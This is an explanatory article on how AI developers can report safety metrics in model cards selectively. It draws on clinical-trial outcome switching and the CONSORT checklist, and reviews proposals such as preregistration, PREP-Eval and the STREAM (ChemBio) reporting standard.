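# Selective and subgroup reporting of safety metrics in AI model cards

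## What model cards report and the clinical trial terms used here

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing the model's purpose, how the developer tested it and its limits. For the leading models, much of the card now covers safety, including how often the model helps with harmful requests, how it responds to users in distress, and whether an attacker can make it act against its user. Developers usually report each result as a safety metric, which is a number from a safety test. The developer chooses which tests to run, which settings to use and which results to publish. Selective reporting is making those choices based on how the results look.

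A model card can give readers a wrong idea of how safe a model is even if every number in it is true, because the most important numbers may be missing or appear two hundred pages in. Clinical researchers have studied this problem, called selective reporting, in drug and treatment trials for more than twenty years, and most of their terms for it also apply to model cards.

### From two pages to 319

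The model card format comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a proposal written mostly by researchers at Google. They proposed a record of one to two pages for a model with a single task, and gave two examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Commercial face recognition had been failing on darker-skinned women, and the errors came to light only after the people affected complained, because the documentation gave little idea of how well such systems worked or for whom. The core of the proposed card was therefore a set of results split by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues noted a precedent in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration had required trial results by age, race and gender since 1998.

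"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine headings, including intended use and caveats. Developers are supposed to explain why they chose their metrics, and they can tailor the contents to the model and the audience. They have therefore chosen what to show since model cards were first proposed.

Today's kind of safety testing came after the model card template. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations, so each developer built that part in its own way. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) complained that these differences make comparison difficult. They also make it hard to tell whether a developer is hiding something or does not know it. NTIA distinguishes model cards from system cards, which describe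 a whole product, often several models working together. Most of the long documents now published with leading models are called system cards, but they are model cards in the wider sense and raise the same questions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June 2026, runs to 319 pages. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the version for general use, with extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 has relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted partners. The card has chapters on dangerous capabilities, harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, its alignment, and its welfare. Anthropic has since published a card for Fable 5.1, on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), on 9 November.

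Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would reach developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by a model's decisions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that everyone from policymakers to end users tends to rely on the disclosed results instead of running tests, partly because reading a result takes no computing power. Most readers probably see only a summary and a table or two of a long card. Even the reviewer who wrote *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* on the forum LessWrong, and who routinely reviews these documents, said he would gloss over whatever had not changed much. A figure's position in the document can therefore matter almost as much as whether it is included.

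### How a safety figure comes about

According to Anthropic's June card, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of harmful requests sent as single messages. That figure depends on several decisions, and a different choice in any of them could have changed it.

A model's score can change when the test prompts change, even if the model has not. Anthropic's prompts cover 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages. Before this release, the company rewrote the prompts on violence to focus less on persuasive justifications and more on choosing weapons, scouting venues and avoiding detection. It warns that its figures for older models may differ from those in earlier cards. Developers also choose how hard to make the prompts, and the same model could do poorly on a hard set and almost perfectly on an easier one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses difficult conversations that are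 representative of real use and built around cases that the company's existing models did not yet handle ideally. OpenAI had introduced this benchmark because models were scoring close to full marks on the older ones.

Then the tester chooses which version of the model to test and which safeguards to include. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the finished model can run with or without safeguards, such as classifiers that block certain topics and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. The 96.94% applies to Fable 5 without a system prompt, reached through the API, the interface that programmers use. With the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the figure is 98.51%, which cuts the failure rate by about half, from 3.06% to 1.49%. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmark without system-level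 safeguards, but it tested how the model treats under-18s with the protections for that age group switched on.

Scores also depend on the test settings. Many models can "think", or write out reasoning before they answer. Anthropic reports an average over both modes for models that work with or without thinking, but a single mode for Fable and Mythos, which always think. The table that places Fable 5 next to the older Claude Opus 4.8 (97.46%) therefore compares a single-mode score with an average of two modes. The number of tries is another setting. In one of OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the model succeeds only if it withstands every one of *n* attacks, so its score can only stay level or fall as *n* grows. OpenAI also revised its figures for HealthBench, a health benchmark, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card because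 the first runs were misconfigured.

A person or a program must also judge each answer. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, the grader is a Claude model. In the company's multi-turn tests, which run over a whole conversation, another Claude model plays a user whose aims and tactics policy experts have described. A rubric written for the risk area is then used to judge whether the tested model behaved well throughout. Because the rubrics differ in difficulty and a stricter one gives a lower score, Anthropic advises against comparing scores across risk areas.

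Developers also choose how to summarize the results. The 96.94% is an aggregate figure, meaning that it pools results from 16 policy areas and seven languages. If the areas were of equal size, a model could get this figure by scoring 96.94% in all of them or, to take an invented example, 99% in fifteen and 66% in the last. Developers can also choose whether to report a margin of error and which older or rival models to list for comparison.

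Anthropic's results for conversations about suicide and self-harm show how far such choices can move a figure for a single model.

| Fable 5, suicide and self-harm | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single message: harmless responses | 99.34% | 99.95% |
| Whole conversation: appropriate throughout | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |

The two rows measure somewhat different things, and the 58% has a wide margin of error. Still, a developer could print only the upper row without publishing anything false, and readers would think the problem nearly solved. A programmer building a support service on the API would most need the lower left figure. Anthropic printed all four figures and mentioned a regression in this area in the card's summary.

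### The same problem in a clinical trial

An outcome is a quantity that a study sets out to measure, and the primary outcome is the one on which the study's main claim rests. For example, the TRIGGER trial compared two rules for transfusing blood in 936 patients with acute bleeding in the upper gut. Hospitals under the liberal rule transfused when a patient's haemoglobin fell below 10 grams per decilitre, while hospitals under the restrictive rule waited until it fell below 8. The primary clinical outcome was further bleeding.

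Kahan and Jairath (2018), in *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, showed that this definition still leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They reanalysed the trial's data with two options for each of three choices, which made eight definitions of one outcome. Bleeding that had never stopped could count along with bleeding that had restarted, or only the latter could count. A doctor either had to see the bleeding directly, for instance through an endoscope, or could also judge by symptoms. The count could end when the patient left hospital or on day 28. They expressed each result as an odds ratio, where a value below 1 means less further bleeding under the restrictive rule. The eight values ran from 0.23, which is very strong evidence in favour of that rule, to 0.94, which is hardly any evidence of a difference. Five of the eight were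 statistically significant. The definition that the investigators had named as their main one gave 0.50.

All eight results are correct and come from the same patients. In a safety test, the rubric and the grader correspond closely to the criteria for a bleed and the method of judging it, and the length of the conversation corresponds roughly to the cut-off day.

An outcome is prespecified if a dated record fixed it before anyone saw the results. TRIGGER published its protocol and analysis plan in 2013, two years before its results appeared in *The Lancet*. Researchers also record their plans in a registry, a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, where anyone can look up what they said they would measure. *COMPare*, a project that checked published trials against their plans, looked for a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, and searched the registry's archive if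 the entry had been amended. A result that tests a prespecified claim is confirmatory, and one found by searching through the data is exploratory, like the other seven odds ratios. The equivalent for a model card is preregistration of the tests. Before testing begins, the developer publishes a dated plan or deposits it with a keeper both sides trust.

Outcome switching means departing from such a plan without saying so. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) list its forms in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*. The right-hand column below gives a possible model card counterpart for each. These counterparts are illustrations, not reports of what any developer did.

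| Form | In a trial | In a model card |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | The registered primary outcome is missing from the publication | A planned test of self-harm conversations does not appear |
| Demoted | The primary outcome turns up as a secondary one | The planned headline figure moves to an appendix |
| Added | A new primary outcome appears | A test outside the plan supplies the headline |
| Promoted | A secondary outcome becomes the primary one | A minor test with a good score moves into the summary |
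| Redefined | "Further bleeding" now covers only bleeding that restarted | The test keeps its name but has a new rubric or prompt set |
| Re-timed | Researchers planned to measure at 24 hours and report the result at 1 hour | Five-turn conversations replace twenty-turn ones |

Real cases of outcome switching can look innocent. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* gives the example of a trial registered with one primary outcome, time to clinical improvement, whose report added a second, death. Doctors might well want to know about deaths. Prieto and colleagues stress that a mismatch does not establish bias by itself. Judging bias also requires knowing when the researchers made the change, what reason they gave, whether they disclosed it, and how it relates to the results. Model cards are harder to judge. Switching means departing from a plan,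 and if a developer has published none, an outsider can only compare the new card with the previous one and guess at the reasons for any differences.

A subgroup is a set of people in a trial who share a characteristic, such as the TRIGGER patients who arrived in shock or those over a certain age. In a model card, a subgroup may be a language, a type of harm or a group of users, and a subgroup figure is the score for one of them. Subgroup figures can show a weakness that isn't visible in the aggregate, but they also give a developer many more numbers to choose from.

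Spin is wording that makes results look better than the figures beside it. Under the definition of bleeding that gave the odds ratio of 0.94, further bleeding occurred in 5.8% of patients under the liberal rule and 4.5% under the restrictive one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Writing that restrictive transfusion "cut further bleeding from 5.8% to 4.5%" would mislead readers even though both figures are correct. Model cards can mislead in the same way. Anthropic wrote that performance on multi-turn child safety tests had improved on an earlier model, "though within the margin of error", and the claim would have been spin without that qualification.

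### Five proposals

Every figure in a selective model card can be correct, so checking the figures' accuracy will not reveal the selection. The competing proposals therefore mostly concern who decides what to report, when they decide, and who can see them do it. One would have developers register their test plans before testing, so that readers can compare the card with the plan. Another would have them report every result in a fixed format, similar to CONSORT, the reporting checklist for clinical trials. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a shared format for AI evaluations, but as a permissive standard rather than a prescriptive checklist. People who follow Mitchell and colleagues want safety figures broken down by language, harm or user group. Sceptics distrust these breakdowns because anyone who examines enough subgroups will find a striking result by chance. Defenders of developers' discretion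 reply that tests become outdated as models improve, and that the people who run them must be free to replace them. Others doubt that any reporting rule will do much until outsiders can check the figures or run the tests themselves.

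## The case for registering test plans before a model is tested

Suppose a model card reports that a new model answered 96.5% of harmful requests safely, against 95% for the model before it. The card would look the same whether the developer ran one test once or picked this result from ten runs of the same test or from twenty different tests. The gain may be real in the first case, but it may be only luck in the others.

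The main argument for preregistration is that a reader cannot judge a reported result without knowing about the unreported ones. A developer's later assurance that it published everything relevant is not enough, because the developer decided what was relevant after seeing the results. If the developer files a plan with a public registry or a trusted third party before testing, the reader can check the model card against it. Preregistration is useful even when developers are honest. Testers have to throw out some runs, for instance when someone has set up the software wrongly, and most people look harder for faults in a disappointing run than in a pleasing one.

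Supporters also point to medicine. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares today's safety tests with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. Thalidomide and other failures led to the modern requirement that trials be large enough and registered in advance. Registration has had mixed results in medicine, but the statistical reason for it applies to any test that can be run more than once.

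### How choosing among results inflates a figure

A developer that chooses which outcomes to put in the summary after seeing the results can report a chance result as an improvement. For example, it might run 20 independent safety tests on a model that is no safer than its predecessor, and call a result an improvement if chance alone would produce one that good only 5% of the time. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly showing no improvement, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false improvement is therefore about 64%.

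Reporting only the best of several runs of one test also makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model's true rate of safe answers is 95% and the test has 500 prompts. The standard error, which measures how far a single run typically strays from the true rate, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about 1 percentage point. The best of ten independent runs will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, or about 96.5%. Unsafe answers will seem to have fallen from 5% to 3.5%, a 30% reduction, even though the model hasn't changed.

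| Number tried | Chance of at least one false improvement among that many tests | Average best score among that many runs | Apparent cut in unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95.0% | none |
| 5 | 23% | 96.1% | 23% |
| 10 | 40% | 96.5% | 30% |
| 20 | 64% | 96.8% | 36% |

Reporting a margin of error doesn't solve this. The usual 95% margin around the best of 20 runs would extend from about 95.3% to 98.3% and miss the true rate, because the formula assumes that the developer ran the test once.

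The table exaggerates the problem by treating the tries as independent. Ten runs on the same 500 prompts share whatever makes those prompts easy or hard, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, the best of ten beats the true rate by about 1.1 points instead of 1.5, and at 0.9 by about half a point. Yang and Chen (2026) studied the same problem in public rankings of language models in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* In their scenarios, 27 related versions of a model needed the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

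Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some developers publish only their best score. To test how much this could help a developer, the team entered two identical copies of one model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, so the gap is unsurprising, but a developer who could withdraw the lower score would have gained those places without having a better model. (Several of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.) The Arena measures general preference, not safety. However, outsiders could count its private entries, whereas they have no such record of the safety tests a developer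 runs on its own computers.

A reader can correct for hidden tries only by knowing how many there were. With 20 planned tests on record, a reader can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 20 and brings the chance of any false improvement back to about 5%. Without that number, Yang and Chen can only say how many hidden tries a published lead would survive under various assumptions about how similar the variants were. In one of their illustrations, a lead holds up against 17 hidden variants but not against 27.

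Their audit also found a problem that registration alone would not solve. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support even before the researchers adjusted for hidden selection. The test was too small to confirm such narrow leads, so a registered plan would have helped only if it had called for a larger test.

### Earlier proposals

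Researchers were proposing registration for machine learning before long safety chapters became common. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) covers programs that forecast an outcome from data, and it includes an example of how much the framing of a task matters. With the same data and the same type of model, a program could predict with close to 100% accuracy whether a social media post would get at least ten re-posts, but it could explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. The first task is easy because few posts ever reach ten. A researcher who tried both might well report only the first.

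Hofman and colleagues proposed a short form in two parts. Before training a model, researchers write down the question, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare the model with. Before opening the test data, they record the final model and its settings. Hofman and colleagues had machine learning researchers try the form on an exercise, and concluded that several of them might otherwise have produced biased estimates of how well their models would do on new data. This result is encouraging, but the evidence comes from interviews and a practice task.

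*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to list the assumptions behind their tests for dangerous capabilities and defend them before outside experts. Two such assumptions are that the testers have thought of every route to harm, and that a model which fails the test task would also fail at the real, more dangerous one. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify its assumptions. This proposal addresses a weakness that registering a dated plan does not, since a developer can register a poor test and then report it faithfully.

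More recent work extends registration to other stages. *Evaluation Cards* includes an item on whether a test's creators registered a public, timestamped design before building it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, recommends registering attack and defence methods before anyone runs them and keeping the null results. It argues that, in their reports, developers may emphasise the defences they tested and omit attacks they never ran or would find difficult to disclose.

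### PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) turned these ideas into a full procedure, *PREP-Eval* (Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations). The group includes two members of the European Commission's AI Office, writing in a personal capacity. The protocol adds registration to a structure borrowed from CRISP-DM, a guide to data-mining projects from the late 1990s. Three of its six phases come before the main testing starts.

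In the first phase, the team writes down why it is testing, what exactly it is testing and what would count as success, including how precise the answer must be. For example, it might decide that a margin of error wider than two points would leave its question unanswered. The team also notes any of its expectations that could bias the design.

In the second phase, design, the team surveys the available tests, picks some and justifies the choice. The protocol warns against relying on a test's popularity alone. The team also specifies which figures it will calculate and how it will express their uncertainty. In the third phase, the team draws up a project plan, circulates it for comment and registers everything so far in a time-stamped repository. It may leave out sensitive details, and it may keep the registration private or share it only with a review board or another trusted party.

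Testing begins in the fourth phase with an optional pilot, a small trial run to find faults. The team records any changes it makes as a result, then collects the full data. In the fifth phase, it explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks whether the statistical assumptions hold. In the sixth, it draws conclusions and files a final report alongside the original registration, explaining every departure from the plan.

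Developers test many versions of a model during training, and registering a plan for each would be impractical. Carro and colleagues suggest that a team could specify at the start which tests will guide development and which it will save for the finished model. Only the second set would need to supply the model card's headline figures.

In the protocol's fifth phase, a team that has looked at its data may still revise the analysis if it documents why. Carro and colleagues accept deviations that are clearly explained, because the purpose of registration is to show which decisions came before the results and which came after. That seems right for a young field, but the protection depends on somebody comparing the registration with the card, and ordinary readers can't do that when the registration is private.

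*IatroBench* (2026), a registered test of whether language models leave out medical information that patients need, shows how researchers can honestly report departures from their plan, even unflattering ones. A table in its appendix lists the registered test, the test as run and the deviation. The researchers had planned to use no system prompt, but they used a generic one. They had also planned to check how often doctors disagreed with the grader and revise the grading prompt if it was too often, but they never ran that check. A reader of an ordinary model card would have had no reason to suspect that the check had been planned.

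Carro and colleagues make a similar complaint about system cards from the largest developers, including the 2025 cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Flash. They found very little explanation of why the developers had chosen the reported benchmarks, or why they had tested some behaviours and not others. They also could not tell whether the models had taken other tests that went unreported. When developers did justify a benchmark, they mainly cited its popularity. Carro and colleagues conclude that readers cannot know whether such results are representative or were picked to look good, though they do not show that any developer picked its results in this way.

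Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol has limits. It is poorly suited to very short timelines and purely exploratory work, adds little to routine tests with settled methods, and takes more effort than writing everything up at the end. They designed it for small and medium-sized teams and think it unlikely to cover everything a big laboratory does for a leading model. It also offers no guidance on whether a given result should stop a release. These limits matter for model cards, which often come from big laboratories working to a launch date. But Carro and colleagues consider the protocol most valuable where people will use the results as evidence in high-stakes decisions, and people use model cards this way too.

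The protocol has little practical record so far. Five of its six worked examples are existing studies that the team recast in the new format, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples show that the forms fit different kinds of test, but they cannot show whether registration would have changed what anyone reported.

### A plan for one chapter of a model card

A registered plan for a model card can be short. The invented example below is for the chapter on harmful requests, in a case where Model B is about to replace Model A.

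| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model B gives a smaller share of unsafe answers than Model A. The claim stands only if the 95% margin around the difference excludes zero. |
| Primary metric | Unsafe answers as a share of all answers to single harmful messages, one answer per prompt. This figure opens the chapter and appears in the card's summary. |
| Prompt set and size | 4,000 prompts: 10 harm areas × 4 languages × 100 prompts. The keeper holds a copy, and the prompts stay secret. |
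| Model version | The version intended for release, with its exact identifier and settings. If the developer changes the model afterwards, it tests again and reports both results. |
| Safeguards | Off for the primary metric: API access, no system prompt, no classifiers. A second run has the consumer product's safeguards on. The card reports both. |
| Grader | A named version of a grading model with a fixed rubric. Two people also judge 400 random answers, and the card reports how often they disagree with the grader. |
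| Comparison model | Model A, tested afresh with the same prompts, settings and grader. |
| Groups | All 10 harm areas and all 4 languages, whatever the results. Any surprising pattern counts as exploratory. |
| Number of runs | One per model and safeguard setting. Only a technical fault justifies another, and the card lists each discarded run with its score. |
| Unusable answers | One retry with the same settings, then the answer counts as unsafe. |
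| Earlier work | Two draft prompt sets tried on Model A, none on Model B. |
| Threshold for concern | An unsafe rate at least 1 point above Model A's, or above 10% in any harm area, with safeguards off. Either result goes in the card's summary. |
| Rule for changes | A dated amendment with a reason. If the developer has already seen results, the card also reports the analysis as first planned. |

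The thresholds are based on the size of the test. If about 5% of answers are unsafe, 4,000 prompts give a standard error of roughly a third of a point for each model and half a point for the difference between them. A gap of 1 point is then about two standard errors, which would seldom happen by chance. A single harm area has 400 prompts and a standard error of 1.1 points, so an area with a true rate of 5% would almost never reach 10% by chance.

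Suppose Model B is slightly worse than Model A without safeguards, at 5.4% unsafe against 5.0%, but better with them, at 2.1% against 2.9%. The developer would want to lead with the results with safeguards. They are true and useful, and the plan lets the developer publish them. But the summary must also include the results without safeguards, and any reader can see which comparison the developer had named as primary.

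The plan needs this much detail because naming only "the unsafe response rate" would leave the prompts, the safeguards and the grader open, just as "further bleeding" left room for eight different results in the TRIGGER trial. The entry on earlier work follows a template in Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which calls for researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before settling on a plan. The rule for unusable answers adapts one from Thomas, Gligorić and Shah's *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026). Both works also address the objection that AI tests are easy to rerun, so a developer could try every option in private and register the one that gave the best result.

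A developer could also follow the plan using 4,000 easy prompts. The threshold for concern offers some protection, because the developer must define a bad result before seeing the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, similarly calls for developers to report what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered that interpretation beforehand. If no plausible score could have caused concern, the test was probably too easy to be very informative.

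### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Leading developers already commit to some thresholds in advance in public policies called safety frameworks, which typically pair a level of dangerous capability with the precautions it requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have followed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and that a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release.

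Publishing a capability threshold is a partial form of prespecification. The developer states in a dated document, often before the model exists, which findings would matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Outsiders can dispute whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic cannot quietly deny having set it.

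Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, says the framework contains next to nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in the system cards. This is like promising to withdraw a drug if it damages the liver without saying which blood test will be used to detect the damage. The developer can still choose the prompts, the settings and the amount of effort after seeing results.

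In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling that out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Instead of relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Developers can also change the thresholds. OpenAI had once committed not to release any model above "medium risk". In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, with a one-line explanation that the new wording better matches the threat Anthropic has in mind. Such changes may be sensible, and Anthropic at least keeps a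 public log with dates and earlier versions, much like the amendment history in a trial registry. In October 2024 it also used the log to report its own lapses: it finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests, and replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it thought better. PREP-Eval calls for the same kind of disclosure in its last phase.

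These frameworks cover catastrophic risks but not most of what a model card reports. Anthropic handles other harms through its usage policy and separate research. Fable 5 scored 58% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets no threshold for such conversations, so Anthropic was free to decide how serious the score was after seeing it.

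## The case for reporting every result in a fixed format

A registered plan helps readers who look it up and compare it with the model card, but most people who use a card simply want to compare models. A hospital choosing between two models for a patient helpline, for example, needs to know how each one handled conversations about self-harm and which safeguards were on. If one developer tested long conversations without safeguards and the other tested single messages with them, the hospital cannot compare the results, even if both developers followed their plans.

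Supporters of reporting checklists prioritize complete and comparable reports. If every card had to cover the same items, readers would know what to look for and notice when one was missing. Filling in the checklist should take little work, because developers already know how many prompts they used, who graded the answers and which version of the model they tested. They need no registry or outside keeper, and they can keep changing their tests until the last week. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), similarly advises testers to state what a test is for and to document its metrics, datasets and procedures.

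### 947 section names

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the documentation of five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They found 947 different section names. Information about using a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licensing under eight.

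Without a fixed format, readers have trouble comparing fifty cards or interpreting a failed search. Someone reading a single card will find the licence whatever its heading, but a reader who searches a long card for "self-harm" and finds nothing can't tell whether the developer never ran such a test, left out the result or used another term.

More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields for every high-impact model, which developers would also publish in machine-readable form. They built a program that searches public documents about a model and has three language models vote on whether each item is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. But the program scores how well the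 documents cover a topic, so a developer that ran five jailbreak tests and described in detail only the one with the best result could still get full marks for jailbreaks.

### What CONSORT requires

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) lists the items that every report of a randomised trial should contain. It dates from 1996 and has had three revisions, the latest in 2025. Two items in the 2010 version deal with outcome switching. Item 6a requires researchers to fully define their prespecified primary and secondary outcomes, including how and when they measured them. Item 6b requires them to report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) explains that item 6b was added because researchers often published outcomes that were not in their protocols and ignored the ones that were.

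Item 6b permits changes, even to the primary outcome, as long as researchers declare them in the paper that reports the results. *COMPare* had to point out this condition to some trial teams. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives an example of a well-declared change. A trial's primary outcome was death from any cause, but fewer patients were dying than the researchers had predicted, so the trial was going to be too small to give a reliable answer. Its steering committee added a second primary outcome, which counted cardiovascular hospital admissions as well as deaths.

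The trial's monitoring board had spotted the problem in a masked analysis, one that did not show who had received which treatment, so the committee is much less likely to have chosen the new outcome because it favoured the treatment. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, a version for trials of social and psychological treatments, gives more specific instructions than item 6b. Researchers should list which outcomes they added, removed or moved between primary and secondary, give their reasons, and say whether they decided before or after collecting the data.

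Researchers can also plan for changes during a trial. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* covers trials whose protocols allow such changes, occasionally even to the choice of primary outcome. Researchers describe the planned changes as part of the design and explain any others separately. A developer could likewise state in advance that it will switch to harder prompts if the model scores above 99% on the current set. That would partly answer the complaint that fixed tests go out of date.

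Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, expanded the list from 25 items to 30. The changes that matter most for selective reporting are these:

| Subject | 2010 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Full definition, including how and when researchers measured each one | Also names the exact variable, the form of the result (such as change from the start), the way of summarising it and the time point |
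| Changes | Changes to outcomes, and important changes to methods, with reasons | Important changes to the trial, including any outcomes or analyses outside the plan, with reasons |
| Harms | All important harms in each group | All harms in each group, and how researchers defined and assessed them |
| Plans | Where to find the protocol, if available | Where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan |
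| Data | No item | Where and how to get anonymised patient data and the analysis code |

The 2010 version of CONSORT let researchers decide which harms were "important" enough to report. The 2025 version removes that choice by dropping the word "important". It also requires researchers to state whether they looked for harms systematically, for instance by asking every patient about the same symptoms, or only noted what came up. Most safety metrics in a model card measure harm, so the revised guidance on harms may be the part of CONSORT that developers most need to copy.

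The item on data sharing only requires researchers to state where and how others can get the data. A typical statement offers it "upon reasonable request", and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* acknowledges that data from most trials are not shared.

CONSORT fixes the content of a report and leaves the layout to authors and journals. An earlier standard, SORT, imposed a rigid layout and failed in a trial run with an editor and authors. Many journals expect authors to submit the CONSORT checklist with a page number beside each item. Experience with this led Schulz and colleagues to split some items in two, because authors could enter a page number for a double item after reporting only half of it. A checklist with page numbers would be an easy improvement to a 319-page system card. Journals that endorse CONSORT tend to publish more complete trial reports, although Hopewell and colleagues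 caution that nobody can prove CONSORT is the cause.

### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

The closest equivalent for model cards is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions and tasks) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six categories. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and leading AI companies. They also had five people use a late draft to score two real model cards, to see whether the scorers agreed with each other.

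| Category | Criteria | Example of what the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered and, if only part of the test, how the developer picked them |
| Model elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) | 3 | Which safeguards were on |
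| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | How long the safety team had to consider the results before release |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a typical test has to meet 19 to 23 of them. Each is worth a point, with half a point for a partial answer. The team wrote an example answer for every criterion and found that a few sentences were often enough.

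The criteria relevant to selective reporting require developers to give results under other important test conditions, such as with different safeguards, or state that they didn't try any. Developers must also state how many runs each published figure is based on. That number wouldn't expose a developer that ran a test ten times and published only the best run, because the developer could truthfully write "one".

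*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a developer half a point for reporting what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and a full point if it also states whether it registered that interpretation in advance. In the sample answer, an invented developer tells the British and American government testing institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. As with CONSORT, the developer may change its mind later if it says so. Read literally, the criterion also gives full marks to a developer that admits it registered nothing. This fits the paper's purpose, which is to judge reporting and not the tests themselves.

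Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a test question about making a pathogen more harmful. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts such information into three levels. Developers can publish benchmark results and a study's limitations, share full threat scenarios and detailed analysis within trusted networks, and disclose a model's specific weaknesses only in private. But a developer could also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer loses no marks for withholding sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement in the card. Readers then know that details were withheld and who has seen them.

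The standard's main limitation is that version 1 does not cover harmful requests, child safety or conversations about suicide, which fill much of a current system card. Its authors think they could easily extend it to cybersecurity or to AI that improves itself. Version 1 was still current in October 2025, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three older model cards, partly to prepare for a revision. No developer appears to have publicly adopted it since.

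### Cards filled in by people and by software

*EvalCards*, from November 2025, covers more and uses a much shorter form. The developer fills in a template with the languages it tested and the types of input and output, such as text or images. It then lists each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method, followed by safety tests, outside risk assessments and footnotes.

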